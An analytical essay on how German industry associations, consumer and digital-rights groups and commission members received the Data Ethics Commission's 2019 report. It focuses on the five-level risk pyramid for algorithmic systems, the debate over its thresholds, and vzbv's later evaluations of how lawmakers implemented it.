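# How industry, civil society and scholars received the 2019 report of Germany's Data Ethics Commission

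## What the commission proposed and who had a hand in it

Germany's Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission, DEK) was a panel of 16 experts that advised the federal government on data and algorithms in 2018 and 2019. On 23 October 2019 it delivered its final Opinion, a 240-page report with 75 recommendations. Roughly half of these concern data, such as who may use it and who may demand access to it. The rest concern algorithmic systems, a term that covers artificial intelligence (AI) but also much simpler software. The commission proposed sorting these systems into five levels by the harm they could do. Whoever runs a system would have no legal duties at the lowest level and more at each level above it, and systems at the highest level would be banned. The members drew this scheme as a pyramid, and much of the later argument about the report concerns it.

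The Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) included the plan for a Data Ethics Commission in their coalition agreement of early 2018. In June of that year the interior and justice ministries wrote down the government's questions, and on 18 July the government set up the commission. According to the English summary of its report, the commission had one year to develop ethical benchmarks and specific recommendations that would protect individuals, preserve social cohesion and promote prosperity.

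The government had grouped its questions under three headings: algorithm-based decisions, AI, and data. The commission kept data and merged the other two, because it saw AI as one of many kinds of algorithmic system and thought most of the ethical and legal questions AI raises also apply to the other kinds. Its proposals are therefore very broad, covering scoring formulas written by hand as well as neural networks.

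The commission had only a year for its work. From September 2018 it met for two days every month, towards the end until late in the evening. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, was one of its members. In *Alle meine Daten*, a speech he gave twelve days after the handover, Kelber (2019) estimated that there was enough work in the commission's questions for five to ten years.

### Who sat on it

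The professors Christiane Wendehorst, who teaches civil law in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist in Cologne, co-chaired the commission. The government chose most members as individuals, for their expertise. Three seats belonged to institutions, which could send different people as needed: the consumer federation vzbv (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband), the industry federation BDI (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie) and the federal data protection commissioner. The heads of all three appear on the membership list: Klaus Müller for the vzbv, Dieter Kempf for the BDI, and Kelber as data protection commissioner.

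The fullest account of the commission's mix of disciplines comes from Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and member of the commission who was data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein. Her article appeared alongside *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020) in FIfF-Kommunikation, the magazine of an association of socially engaged computer scientists. Hansen writes that law, medical ethics, philosophy, theology, economics, computer science and statistics were all represented, but lawyers outnumbered every other discipline. She adds that few members had thorough training in ethics, despite the commission's name, and that there were far fewer people who work with information technology than lawyers. According to the membership list, five of the 16 members held chairs in law and two held chairs in computer science or software engineering.

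Hansen thought the number of lawyers fitted the mandate, but she was concerned that the same word can mean quite different things to a lawyer and to a computer scientist. A mixed group needs time at the start to discover such differences, and the one-year deadline left little time for this. Her concern is also relevant to the pyramid, whose meaning depends heavily on a few adjectives.

All members adopted the recommendations by consensus. Kelber recalled advocates of free medical research arguing with defenders of patient data, and advocates of digital business with defenders of employees, and praised their readiness to compromise. The president of the BDI and the director of the vzbv therefore both endorsed all 75 recommendations, including the pyramid. Some of those who later commented on the report were thus judging their own work. vzbv's *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*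 (2020), for instance, lists tasks for the government, drawn from a report that the federation's director had helped to write. Kelber's speech is a member's defence of the result, and Hansen's article, though more detached, is also an insider's account.

### What the commission meant by "algorithmic system" and "criticality"

The commission wanted assessments to cover more than code. Under recommendation 36, an assessor has to look at "the sociotechnical system as a whole". That includes every component of an application and all the people involved, from the choice of training data through the setting in which the system is used to its later evaluation and correction.

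Hansen, in FIfF-Kommunikation, explains the point with a spam filter. Many people do not understand how their filter's algorithm works, but they need not do without one, because it can move suspect messages into a folder that they check from time to time, so no mail gets lost. The folder and the habit of checking it are as much a part of the algorithmic system as the code, and they keep the possible harm small. The same code could therefore be placed on different levels depending on the system around it.

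The commission also distinguished systems by how much they leave to a human:

- In an *algorithm-based* decision, a person decides with the help of information that an algorithm has calculated.
- In an *algorithm-driven* decision, a person still decides, but the system's output narrows the real room for choice.
- In an *algorithm-determined* decision, the consequence follows automatically, with no human decision in the individual case.

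The commission sets a system's level by its "criticality", which rests on its potential for harm (*Schädigungspotenzial*). The German summary defines this potential as the "Kombination aus der Wahrscheinlichkeit eines Schadenseintritts und der Schwere des zu befürchtenden Schadens", the combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe one must fear it to be. The English version has a two-part test of "the likelihood that harm will occur and the severity of that harm". The labels on the pyramid mention only the potential for harm, so a reader who knows just the graphic could take it for a scale of severity alone.

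The commission then listed what bears on each half. Severity depends on:

- which rights are at stake, such as privacy, life and physical integrity, or protection from discrimination
- how large the harm to one person could be, including harm that is hard to express in money
- how many people the system affects, and what the harm adds up to
- the damage to society as a whole, which may be far greater than the sum of the individual cases

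The likelihood of harm depends on the algorithm's role in the decision, the decision's complexity, its effects and whether they are reversible, though reversibility seems to bear more on severity than on likelihood. Both likelihood and severity may also vary with whether the operator is a public authority or a private company and, for a company, with its market power. In its summary, the commission assigned no weights or thresholds to these factors.

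### The five levels

The computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had already worked out the idea of sorting systems by level. The commission labelled its own levels as follows.

| Level | Potential for harm, in German | The commission's English version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ohne oder mit geringem | zero or negligible |
| 2 | gewisses | some |
| 3 | regelmäßiges oder deutliches | regular or significant |
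| 4 | erhebliches | serious |
| 5 | unvertretbares | untenable |

The examples below are the report's own, as Kelber relayed them in his speech.

**Level 1** covers things like the algorithm in a drinks machine. The operator has no special duties here, only the general quality requirements that apply to any product. Kelber thought it obvious that the great majority of algorithms belong on this level. Wendehorst (2024), in *Datenethikkommission revisited*, likewise stressed the pyramid's large "green area". Bitkom, a digital industry association without a seat on the commission, complained in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that even the drinks machine's algorithm was assigned a potential for harm.

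Specific regulation begins at **level 2**, which includes, for example, dynamic pricing that does not depend on who the buyer is. From this level upwards, the commission wanted operators to disclose that they use an algorithmic system (recommendation 45) and to publish a risk assessment (recommendation 49). The assessment should cover dangers outside data protection, such as discrimination or loss of property, and include error rates, where relevant for particular groups. Supervisors could demand information and carry out checks after the fact. Kelber tied such checks to a reasoned suspicion that the system was misbehaving. He also mentioned industry codes of conduct, which supervisory authorities would approve and which would include quality tests of the training data.

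Personalised pricing, where the seller tailors the price to the individual customer, could belong on **level 3**. In addition to meeting the level 2 requirements, an operator might need a licence before using the system. In recommendation 41, the commission says only that licensing "may be justified", and Kelber spoke of licences for specific cases. In recommendation 54, the commission goes somewhat further and calls licensing or preliminary checks useful for levels 3 and 4.

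The example for **level 4** is the assessment of people's creditworthiness by companies with massive market power. The commission asked for much stricter oversight and transparency at this level. An operator might have to publish the factors in the calculation, their relative weight, the data behind them and the decision model itself. Supervisors might also get a live interface that lets them monitor the system continuously. The mention of market power follows from the definition of criticality and suggests that a small lender with the same scoring model could be placed on a lower level.

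**Level 5** is for systems that the law should ban, completely or in part. The example is killing by autonomous weapons. The commission's distinction between kinds of decision matters here, because Kelber specified that he meant algorithm-determined killing and that this must be kept clearly separate from software that only helps a human recognise objects.

The report qualifies most of the duties on levels 2 to 4 with "for example" or "may". The commission gave lawmakers options for each level and left the choice to them. This may be partly because the report was a consensus among 16 people with such different interests, though neither Kelber nor Hansen gives this as the reason.

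The labels are harder to tell apart in German than in English. *Gewisses* means "a certain", an amount that the speaker leaves open. *Deutliches* means "clear" or "marked", and *erhebliches* means "considerable" or "substantial". A German newspaper could use either of these last two words for the same rise in rents. "Serious", the official translation of *erheblich*, is stronger than the original, so the step from level 3 to level 4 looks bigger in English. *Gering* means "low" or "slight", which is more than the English version's "negligible", so a German reader has to distinguish a "slight" potential for harm from "a certain" potential.

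*Regelmäßiges*, the other half of the label for level 3, means "regular", or in legal German often "as a rule". It seems to describe how often harm occurs, while *deutliches* describes how much. A label that refers to both makes sense because criticality combines likelihood and severity, but only level 3 has one.

### The missing test and the proposed EU regulation

The commission expected systems to be sorted by more than these adjectives. Its recommendations 36 to 43 build on one another, starting with the principle in recommendation 36 that the greater the potential for harm, the stricter the requirements and the deeper the state's intervention should be. In recommendation 37, the commission asks for a single model for determining this potential in all algorithmic systems, and calls on the legislator to define the test, a *Prüfschema* with criteria, on the basis of the report's ethical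 and legal principles. Recommendation 38 lists the kinds of rules that should follow, including mechanisms for correction and oversight, requirements that results be explainable, and a clear allocation of responsibility and liability. The five levels follow in recommendations 39 to 42, and the commission introduces them as a useful first step.

Recommendation 37 somewhat weakens the complaint that the pyramid's labels are vague, because a proper test was supposed to underlie them. Wendehorst's 2024 slides described the classification as reviewable and based on a catalogue of criteria. The report supplied factors for such a catalogue, but in October 2019 lawmakers still had to do the most difficult part, which was turning them into a test that puts a given product on level 2 or level 3. These eight recommendations also do not settle whether the operator or an authority would apply the test.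 In recommendation 55, the commission wanted supervision to lie mainly with the authorities that already oversee each sector.

The commission looked above all to the EU to legislate. Recommendation 43 proposes a new EU regulation on algorithmic systems, the *Verordnung für Algorithmische Systeme* or EUVAS ("EU-ASR" in the English summary). This horizontal regulation would apply across all sectors and set out which systems are admissible, how to design them, what operators must disclose, what rights affected people have, which safeguards operators need and who supervises them. More specific laws for individual sectors, at EU level and in the member states, would fill in the details, again guided by criticality.

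The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already covered some of the same issues as the new regulation, and in recommendation 44 the commission asked lawmakers to reconsider where one should end and the other begin. An algorithmic system can injure people or cost them money without processing any personal data, and data protection law does not cover such cases. The commission also thought that the new regulation might need to be more flexible than the GDPR and adapt more closely to risk. Elsewhere in the summary, it warned that overly rigid and detailed laws could slow German companies down. Kelber thought developers would benefit from legal certainty and equal conditions of competition if the regulation bound everyone who offers a system on the EU market.

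The EU later wrote a horizontal law with levels of risk, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Wendehorst, assessing the work of the Data Ethics Commission as one of its members, concluded in January 2024 that its theoretical concepts, including the pyramid, had guided EU lawmakers, but that hardly anything had happened at national level except where interest groups pressed hard for it.

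## Industry's case that the report would overregulate

On the day of the handover, Bitkom (2019) warned in a press release of *Regulierungswut*, a mania for regulation. Its president, Achim Berg, cited satnav routes, weather forecasts and song recommendations as examples of everyday algorithms, and said that very few of them carry a risk of discrimination or a danger to life and limb. Bitkom argued that the commission should have identified a narrow class of algorithms that might need special rules, but had put nearly all algorithms under general suspicion (*Generalverdacht*). It considered a risk assessment for every algorithm unnecessary and, given the number of applications, impossible in practice. It said that existing contract, consumer, anti-discrimination, liability and data protection law should be enough to prevent misuse in most cases.

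eco, the association of the German internet industry, reacted on the same day and in much the same tone. Its chair, Oliver Süme, spoke of "regulatory fantasies", and eco (2019) named EUVAS, the proposed EU regulation, as the main one. Since algorithms are the basis of digital transformation, Süme argued, a general law on them could put the brakes on all of it. eco also saw no need for mandatory labels on chatbots and pointed to self-regulation, such as its own complaints office for illegal online content.

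The harshest verdict came from Eline Chivot, an analyst in the Brussels office of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She wrote that if the EU followed the German recommendations, it would set a global standard: "a blueprint on what to do to fail in the ...". Meyer (2019) quoted her in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold*, an article for Fortune, and added that the centre reliably defends the tech industry against heavy regulation. The centre does not disclose its funding, but it is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which has taken money from Google and IBM, among others.

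The BDI's president sat on the commission and had agreed to the recommendations that Berg and Süme attacked, including EUVAS. He had signed a compromise, which doesn't show that he was enthusiastic about it, but his agreement means that the digital associations' objections cannot be taken as the settled view of German industry.

In a speech in November 2019, Kelber rejected the belief that digitalisation benefits from as little regulation as possible. He said lawmakers had regulated new technology since the 19th century at the latest, with undeniable success in product safety and worker protection. This is a good reply to anyone who opposes regulation as such, but it does little to answer Bitkom's complaint, which was mostly about where the commission had set the threshold.

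### Bitkom's statement of April 2020

Bitkom (2020) made its full case in a 46-page statement dated 2 April, which addresses most of the recommendations one by one and is friendlier than the press release. Like the commission, Bitkom rejected the idea that data can be owned like a physical thing, and it opposed a general duty on companies to share their data. It welcomed more staff for the data protection authorities and hoped that some of the new staff would advise companies. It also liked the commission's interest in data trustees, which manage people's data on their behalf, and agreed that autonomous systems should not become legal persons liable for the damage they cause. Bitkom found the pyramid "interesting" in principle.

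Its objections to the rest add up to a serious argument. A scheme that covers all software needs a threshold at which duties begin, and the commission set it low. The duties cost money even if a system turns out to be harmless. Because the labels are vague, a company cannot be sure in advance which duties will apply, and a cautious company may decide not to use the software. Society then loses the benefits the software would have brought, and the scheme does not account for this loss.

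### Is everything under suspicion?

Bitkom complained that the commission had never defined "algorithmic system" and that its recommendations were therefore vague and far too broad. The complaint about the definition is hard to defend, because recommendation 36, which Bitkom reprinted, sets out what belongs to such a system.

Bitkom was right about the breadth, though, because the report sets no outer limit on what counts as an algorithmic system. The commission deliberately covered more than AI, and if even the drinks machine counts, it is hard to think of software that does not.

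A broad scope does no harm by itself if most systems have no duties. But Bitkom claimed that the thresholds were so imprecise that even a washing machine or a vending machine would no longer be "risk-free" and would therefore, in the commission's opinion, need regulation. This is wrong, since the commission put the vending machine on level 1, where operators have no special duties. Bitkom knew this, because one page earlier it had used the same machine as an example of the level that needs no special rules. Kelber said it was a mystery to him how critics could seriously see a general suspicion in the commission's approach.

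Bitkom had a better point about the drinks machine when it questioned whether, if this was the example of a safe system, everything more dangerous would need supervision. The commission drew a large green area on its pyramid, but Bitkom wanted more and better examples of what belongs there. The commission's next example, dynamic pricing, is already on level 2. Berg's navigation devices and song recommendations are presumably near the border, but it is not obvious on which side. In FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen called the spam filter "less critical" but did not assign it to a level.

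Level 1 also has exceptions. Under recommendation 45, operators would have to label a system at any level if people could mistake it for a human in an ethically relevant way. The labelling duty that eco disliked for chatbots would therefore apply even to harmless ones. In recommendation 68, the commission classed public authorities' use of algorithmic systems as particularly sensitive in general and wanted at least a comprehensive risk assessment. Bitkom replied that public bodies, too, have more and less critical cases, and that the commission should apply its own model to them. Bitkom's objection seems right to the extent that the recommendation, read literally, covers the software a town hall uses to hand out appointments.

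Berg's claim about assessing every single algorithm is also partly right. The commission wanted published risk assessments only from level 2 upwards, but someone still has to examine a system before placing it on level 1. This is quick for a drinks machine, but it may take much longer for a program that a company keeps adapting to new uses, and the company may have to repeat it each time.

### Telling the levels apart

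Bitkom found the levels hard to distinguish, especially 3 and 4, and said nobody could put the labels into practice as they stood. The commission had left the actual test to lawmakers, so Bitkom was partly asking for something the commission wanted too. But Bitkom also raised good questions about whether companies or an authority would classify systems, and what would happen to a system that continues to learn after it is licensed. In Bitkom's view, either companies could sell only "locked" algorithms, which no longer change, or the authority would have to keep checking permanently. The commission proposed a live interface for continuous supervision, but only for level 4, while licences could begin at level 3.

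Bitkom also argued that five fixed categories don't fit how people use software, because a company may develop an algorithm for one purpose, extend it to a second and then combine it with other programs in a new context. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a system's category depends on its setting and can change with its use.

Bitkom wrote that the commission spoke only of an abstract potential for harm and did not seem to consider how likely the harm was, as risk assessments usually do. This complaint is mistaken, because likelihood is half of the definition of potential for harm in the commission's summary. The misreading is understandable, since none of recommendations 36 to 42 mentions likelihood. Bitkom (2020) dropped the complaint when it condensed its statement into its 20 most important points, but it still mentioned the vending machine.

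### Dynamic pricing

The two sides' disagreement is clearest in the commission's example for level 2, online shops that set prices by criteria such as supply and demand. Bitkom quotes the report's assessment that the potential for harm from such pricing is "meist gering" (mostly low) but still crosses the threshold of relevance, for example because of hidden discrimination.

Suppose a shop uses software that raises the price of raincoats when stocks run low. On level 2, the shop would have to tell its customers that an algorithm sets the prices, and to what extent. It would also have to write and publish a risk assessment. According to recommendation 49, this should describe the data and the logic of the model, give measures of quality and fairness, and cover risks to self-determination, privacy, physical integrity, property and equal treatment. The shop could cover some of these risks in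 a line, such as physical integrity, which raincoat prices are unlikely to affect. A supervisory authority could demand information and carry out checks after the fact, and customers might have a right to information too. The shop would not need a licence or have to publish its formula.

Hidden discrimination could occur here if the software adjusts prices to demand in each delivery area. Everyone in an area then pays the same price, so the shop does not personalise prices, but the people in the expensive areas may have something in common, such as their income or origin. How often this happens is an empirical question.

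Bitkom thought the commission went too far when it linked supply and demand to hidden discrimination and concluded that regulation was needed. Its comments on other recommendations explain why. A risk assessment is a lot of work if a company takes it seriously. Bitkom wrote that companies had learned from the GDPR's data protection impact assessments that such assessments eventually become redundant for established procedures and make sense only for new ones with new purposes. Raising prices when goods become scarce is a long-established procedure, although doing it automatically, thousands of times a day, is less established.

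Bitkom also disliked the label, which it thought would suggest to customers that algorithms are fundamentally dangerous. It doubted that people gain anything from knowing that a machine handled their request if they got everything they asked for. A possible alternative would be a right to a manual check for people whom an automated decision puts at a disadvantage. This would be useful to someone refused a bank loan, but less so to someone buying a raincoat, because an employee checking the price would presumably confirm that stocks are low.

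The wording of the dynamic pricing example supports Bitkom's case better than Bitkom's own comments do. The commission described dynamic pricing with "gering", the adjective from the label of level 1, but placed it on level 2 because of a "threshold of relevance" that appears in neither label. If the commission's own example is this hard to place, companies would probably find it hard to place their products too.

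### What happens without the algorithm?

Bitkom also asked the commission to consider how people would make the same decision without software, and how many mistakes they would make. An algorithm that learns from biased decisions will reproduce the bias. But the bias existed before, and Bitkom argued that in many cases the algorithm brings it to light, so that people can reduce it.

Suppose a bank's employees refuse loans to eight out of 100 good borrowers, and its software refuses five. Those five refusals count as harm on the commission's scale, even though the software is an improvement on the bank's old practice. The factors that the commission listed for setting criticality levels do not include such a comparison, although its members were aware that doing without technology can also do harm. Their recommendation 68 obliged the state to use the best available technology, including algorithmic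 systems, and Kelber mentioned their view that not using data can be unethical too.

I think this is Bitkom's strongest objection, although comparing software with human decision-makers would not always favour the software. Faulty software can affect every applicant, not just the cases one prejudiced employee handles, and the commission took into account how many people a system affects. A fair comparison also requires error rates, including those for particular groups, which the commission wanted operators to publish from level 2 upwards. Bitkom responded to that proposal mainly by asking who would define and check such measures.

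### One law for everything

Bitkom insisted that regulation had to be "vertical", or sector by sector. It asked where existing law fell short and whether algorithms were so new that they needed a general law this early. It argued that general principles are hard to implement across all software, as the GDPR had shown. In a survey by Bitkom's own research arm, 95% of companies thought they could not implement the GDPR completely, though complete implementation is a high bar. Bitkom preferred practical guidance for companies and administrative rules for public bodies.

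The commission also wanted sectoral rules, but under a general regulation. Bitkom warned that supervisors in different sectors might then judge the same tool differently, and that its manufacturer would face contradictory demands on its basic design. This is plausible, but a company that sells the same software to banks and hospitals could have the same problem under purely sectoral laws.

Bitkom also expected a second law to duplicate and contradict the GDPR, which already requires impact assessments for some uses of personal data. It pointed out that these assessments have to consider all rights and freedoms of the people concerned, not just their privacy. This is a reasonable concern for systems that process personal data, and the commission itself wanted lawmakers to rethink the division of labour. But if software that prices raincoats uses no personal data, the GDPR does not require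 an assessment that a second law could duplicate. For such cases, Bitkom argued instead that the commission had not provided enough evidence of harm to justify new rules.

### Small firms and trade secrets

Bitkom argued that risk assessments cost small firms and start-ups more, relative to their size, than large companies. It made this argument against both the duties at level 2 and the proposal that operators of critical systems name a contact person for the authorities. It also called the documentation duties in recommendation 50 extremely time-consuming. It did not estimate these costs in euros, so it is hard to say how large the burden would have been.

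Hansen took the opposite view in Fortune, telling Meyer that companies should be cautious about deploying AI but that the recommendations should not hamper innovation. She said regulation also helps companies "because they know what guarantees to demand from their suppliers". A small shop can do little to examine the pricing software it buys, so a standard set of guarantees could save it work, though providing them is a cost for the small firm that writes the software. Hansen's examples were medicine and autonomous vehicles, where mistakes can kill people. These examples support strict rules for dangerous sectors, which is fairly close to what Bitkom wanted, but they are weaker support for regulating online shops.

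Level 4 raises concerns about trade secrets because operators might have to publish information that includes the weights in their calculations. Bitkom asked who would receive this information and how the law would balance disclosure against business secrets and intellectual property. The commission called for "publication", so the information would be available to anyone. A credit-scoring company would object to this, since the weights are a large part of what it sells. The commission called for safeguards for operators in recommendation 48, on access for journalists and researchers, but included none in recommendation 41, which contains the duty to publish.

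Bitkom's objection on liability was weaker, because it rejected a general strict liability for algorithmic systems, which the commission had not asked for. Under such a rule, operators would pay for damage even when they were not at fault, and Bitkom said that the law reserves this for exceptionally dangerous activities. In recommendation 75, the commission considered it very likely that lawmakers would need selective changes to fault-based liability, new cases of strict liability, or both, depending among other things on a system's criticality.

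### Three tiers instead of five levels

Bitkom also sketched an alternative with three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** Lawmakers identify scenarios that are generally uncritical and permit them directly.
- **Tier 2:** Everything in the grey area is allowed if the operator has taken sufficient technical and organisational measures. If a code of conduct for the sector backs these up, the law treats the system as if it were on tier 1.
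- **Tier 3:** Lawmakers identify scenarios that are generally critical and ban them, ideally with a date for reviewing the ban.

This has clear advantages for a company. The online shop would check whether the law lists demand-based pricing as uncritical. If it doesn't, the shop could join its sector's code. Labels, published assessments and licences do not appear in the sketch.

The middle tier is a problem because it would probably have to hold nearly everything that the commission spread over levels 2 to 4, from the raincoats to credit scoring by a company with massive market power. Somebody would still have to decide which scenarios are uncritical and which measures are sufficient, as Bitkom's own questions had pointed out. Tier 3 could also be stricter than the pyramid. The commission reserved bans for "untenable" potential for harm, whereas Bitkom's sketch bans whatever is "generally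 critical", which might include some systems that the commission would only have licensed. Bitkom presumably did not intend this. It offered the sketch as something one "could think about" and left it out of the 20-point version.

The two sides were closer on codes of conduct than the press releases suggest. Kelber counted sector codes among the instruments for level 2, if supervisory authorities approved them. Bitkom warned that codes must not exist only on paper, and that companies might abuse them if signing up brings large advantages and nobody checks compliance. Under Bitkom's proposal the advantage would be very large, since a code could move a system out of the grey area altogether. Yet the sketch does not require an authority to approve the code first.

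## Consumer and digital-rights groups: support with reservations

The consumer federation vzbv thought existing law had serious gaps, while Bitkom and eco thought it was enough to prevent most misuse of algorithms. Digital-rights activists had been calling for tighter rules for years. Meyer wrote in Fortune that the recommendations were mostly "music to the ears" of these activists, though they had some reservations. The only such group Meyer named was AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decision-making.

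### AlgorithmWatch and the gaps between levels

AlgorithmWatch published *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind* in the week of the handover. Meyer reported that AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the proposals but found other aspects "blurry". It considered the five levels the commission's central recommendation on algorithms, and wondered how anyone would develop the "overarching model" for sorting systems into them. It wrote that thousands of systems already exist and that several of them "might fall between categories".

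The levels cover every degree of potential harm, from none to untenable, but a system can be so close to a border that nobody can say which side it is on. For example, dynamic pricing is on level 2, and personalised pricing may be on level 3. Suppose the raincoat shop charges a different price in each delivery area. If the areas are whole cities, this looks like dynamic pricing. If they shrink to single streets and then to single buildings, the price gradually becomes personal, and at some point the shop may need a licence. The shop can't tell from the labels "some" and "regular or significant" where that point is.

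Bitkom later used much the same complaint to argue against the scheme. AlgorithmWatch broadly approved of the scheme's direction and raised the issue as an open question. This is closer to the commission's own view, since recommendation 37 had left the actual test to lawmakers. Scholars have since examined the problem in more detail.

AlgorithmWatch was fairly sympathetic to the report but overstated its strictness, as Bitkom did when attacking it. AlgorithmWatch wrote in its summary that systems on level 3 "should undergo an approval procedure", but the commission had written only that licensing "may be justified".

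AlgorithmWatch expected the recommendations to reach the EU soon because Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, is German and wanted to propose AI rules by March 2020. The EU did move in that direction, but more slowly than AlgorithmWatch expected. The Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document, in February 2020 and a draft law in April 2021.

### What vzbv asked for

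vzbv had helped to write the recommendations, so its support was to be expected and is not independent evidence that they were good. It is more informative to look at which of them it stressed. vzbv drew up a list of 12 tasks for the federal government, and vzbv's *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* is a list of ten for EU legislators. Both begin with EUVAS, the proposed EU regulation. The German list also asks for supervisory authorities with enough money, staff and technology, and for a national competence centre that would support them with technical and regulatory expertise.

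Bitkom's president had illustrated everyday algorithms with satnavs and song recommendations. vzbv cited digital assistants that choose for consumers by opaque criteria, manipulated rankings on online marketplaces, machines that phone people without being recognisable as machines, and systems that analyse emotions in real time. Both sets are realistic, and each organisation chose examples that supported its case.

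Two of vzbv's demands concerned gaps in the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes without a human, and vzbv wanted to extend it to decisions that a machine prepares and a human often adopts unchecked, such as when a bank employee could overrule a credit score but never does. The article would then cover many of what the commission called algorithm-driven decisions, as well as algorithm-determined ones. vzbv also wanted rules for profiling itself, with absolute limits, because it thought companies intrude deeply into people's rights when they analyse and rate their behaviour, whatever the companies later decide.

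vzbv and Bitkom were closer on data. Both opposed the idea that data can be owned like a physical object, and both were interested in data trustees. But vzbv saw considerable dangers in trustees who present themselves as neutral while pursuing their own business interests, so it wanted a law that sets out trustees' duties and rules out such conflicts of interest.

vzbv and Bitkom disagreed about what the GDPR's impact assessments already cover. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), the first of three evaluations of how lawmakers were implementing the report, describes these assessments as limited to data protection. Article 35 mostly supports Bitkom's broader reading, because it requires companies to assess risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. vzbv had a better argument for a new duty, though, since the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish their assessments.

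vzbv's general argument for transparency was about trust. Outsiders can't tell whether a system obeys the law or discriminates against some consumers, so much of their distrust is justified. If lawmakers adopted the commission's proposals on transparency, quality and oversight, vzbv argued, consumers would trust algorithmic systems more and accept them in everyday life. Bitkom feared that labels would make harmless systems look dangerous. vzbv's prediction probably doesn't hold for every system, because published error rates should lower people's trust in a bad one, but that would be useful to consumers too.

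### Three evaluations

vzbv published its evaluations in April 2020, October 2020 and October 2021. Each covers the same ten topics. For each topic, vzbv rated on a five-step scale how far lawmakers had taken up the commission's advice: not at all, barely, partly, largely or fully. It also noted whether the process had not begun, had begun or was complete. The later evaluations express the scale as one to five stars.

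In April 2020, vzbv rated three topics as not implemented, five as barely implemented and two as partly implemented. No topic received either of the two highest ratings. The table compares these ratings with the comments in vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021), written when a draft of the AI Act already existed.

| Topic | Rating, April 2020 | vzbv's comment, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling and automated decisions | Barely | Good requirements for training data, but for too few systems |
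| Anonymisation | Barely | Support for research, but no ban on de-anonymisation in Germany's data strategy |
| Data trustees | Barely | Welcome rules in the EU's draft Data Governance Act |
| Moving data to another provider | Partly | Nothing in Germany's data strategy; planned EU duties only for some services of the largest companies |
| Risk-based regulation | Barely | Several risk classes, but with gaps |
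| Labelling | Barely | Labels planned for three areas, including deepfakes |
| Individual explanations of decisions | Not | No such duty in the draft |
| Published risk assessments | Not | No duty to publish |
| Documentation | Partly | Duties planned, but for too few systems |
| National competence centre | Not | No initiative by the federal government |

The ratings are rough. vzbv did not explain how it turned its findings into scores, and it rated data trustees as "barely implemented" although it noted that the process had not begun. The ten topics cover 11 of the 75 recommendations, which vzbv chose for their importance to consumers. Each topic has one score for the federal government and the European Commission together, although vzbv assigned most of the work to EU legislators. The first evaluation came six months after the report, when no EU law on the subject could have been ready,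 so the low scores mostly reflect what the government and the Commission had planned.

The competence centre is the clearest test of the German government's response to the report, because vzbv considered it the government's job alone. The government had set up an observatory for AI in work and society, but vzbv saw no sign in its remit that it would directly support supervisory authorities. In 2021, vzbv still knew of no plan for a centre. It hoped the government would equip the market surveillance authority proposed in the draft AI Act well enough to take on this role.

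By October 2020, the debate had moved on to the European Commission's White Paper. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020) criticises the White Paper's approach as binary, because a system would be either high-risk, with many duties, or not. The federal government had asked for finer distinctions but did not adopt the five levels, and it said only that labels "may be necessary". vzbv also thought the European Commission defined harm too narrowly and overlooked economic losses. In April it had given the example of software that analyses someone's social media posts and helps decide whether they may use an online marketplace.

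The October 2020 evaluation also contains vzbv's best argument against Bitkom's preference for sectoral rules. A German parliamentary study commission had published preliminary recommendations on AI, sorted by areas such as health, work and mobility. vzbv found most of the Data Ethics Commission's consumer protections somewhere in them, but each applied only to its own area. Consumers would therefore have no such protection in areas the recommendations didn't cover, such as finance or online shopping, until lawmakers noticed each gap and filled it.

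The draft AI Act had several risk classes, as vzbv had demanded, but vzbv called the scheme unbalanced and patchy. It thought that the bans were too narrow and that the list of high-risk uses left out many systems that could cost consumers a lot of money, such as "lie detectors" used by insurers. In many cases there would also be no independent check on whether companies met the requirements. In October 2021 vzbv concluded, almost as it had a year and a half earlier, that the European Commission and the federal government remained well behind the recommendations. It found the government too hesitant in the EU negotiations and thought that both the government and the Commission seemed to be under strong pressure from business.

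Table.Media's *VZBV criticizes incomplete implementation of DEK recommendations* (2021) calls the result "a mixed picture", which fits the comments on individual topics better than vzbv's own summary does. Some of what vzbv called gaps was close to what Bitkom had wanted in 2019, which was special rules for a narrow class of algorithms. One gap later shrank because the final AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

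vzbv stated in all three evaluations that it had been a member of the commission. It argued that consumers, business, academia and civil society had been represented in equal measure, so the recommendations expressed a "broad social consensus". This goes too far, given how Bitkom and eco reacted. vzbv was also measuring the government against a standard it had helped to set. Its findings of fact, such as the missing competence centre, don't depend on that standard, but the judgement that lawmakers ought to have done more does.

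vzbv also took the recommendations to parliament. In a statement to the Bundestag, vzbv's *Rechte der Verbraucher in der datengetriebenen Gesellschaft stärken*, it welcomed the government's intention to examine how to limit the risks of algorithmic decisions. It added that this was not enough and that the government should adopt the specific controls the commission had proposed.

### Are voluntary commitments enough?

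eco had pointed to self-regulation, and Bitkom wanted codes of conduct to carry considerable legal weight. The commission's own position was in between. According to the summary in DataEthics.eu's *German Data Ethics Commission*, it held that ethical principles cannot replace regulation, but also that the law cannot and should not cover everything that matters ethically.

The board of the computer scientists' association FIfF was harsher. In a speech at its 2019 conference, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation, it said that voluntary commitments had repeatedly been an excuse for not really taking responsibility. The speech was about AI in general and did not respond to the report.

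In the same issue, Veronika Thiel's *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("much ado about little", 2020) describes a survey of guidelines on the ethical development of software. She began it for AlgorithmWatch in May 2019, five months before the report came out. By October she had found 109 guidelines from 95 bodies, including 25 civil society organisations, 24 private companies and 18 government bodies.

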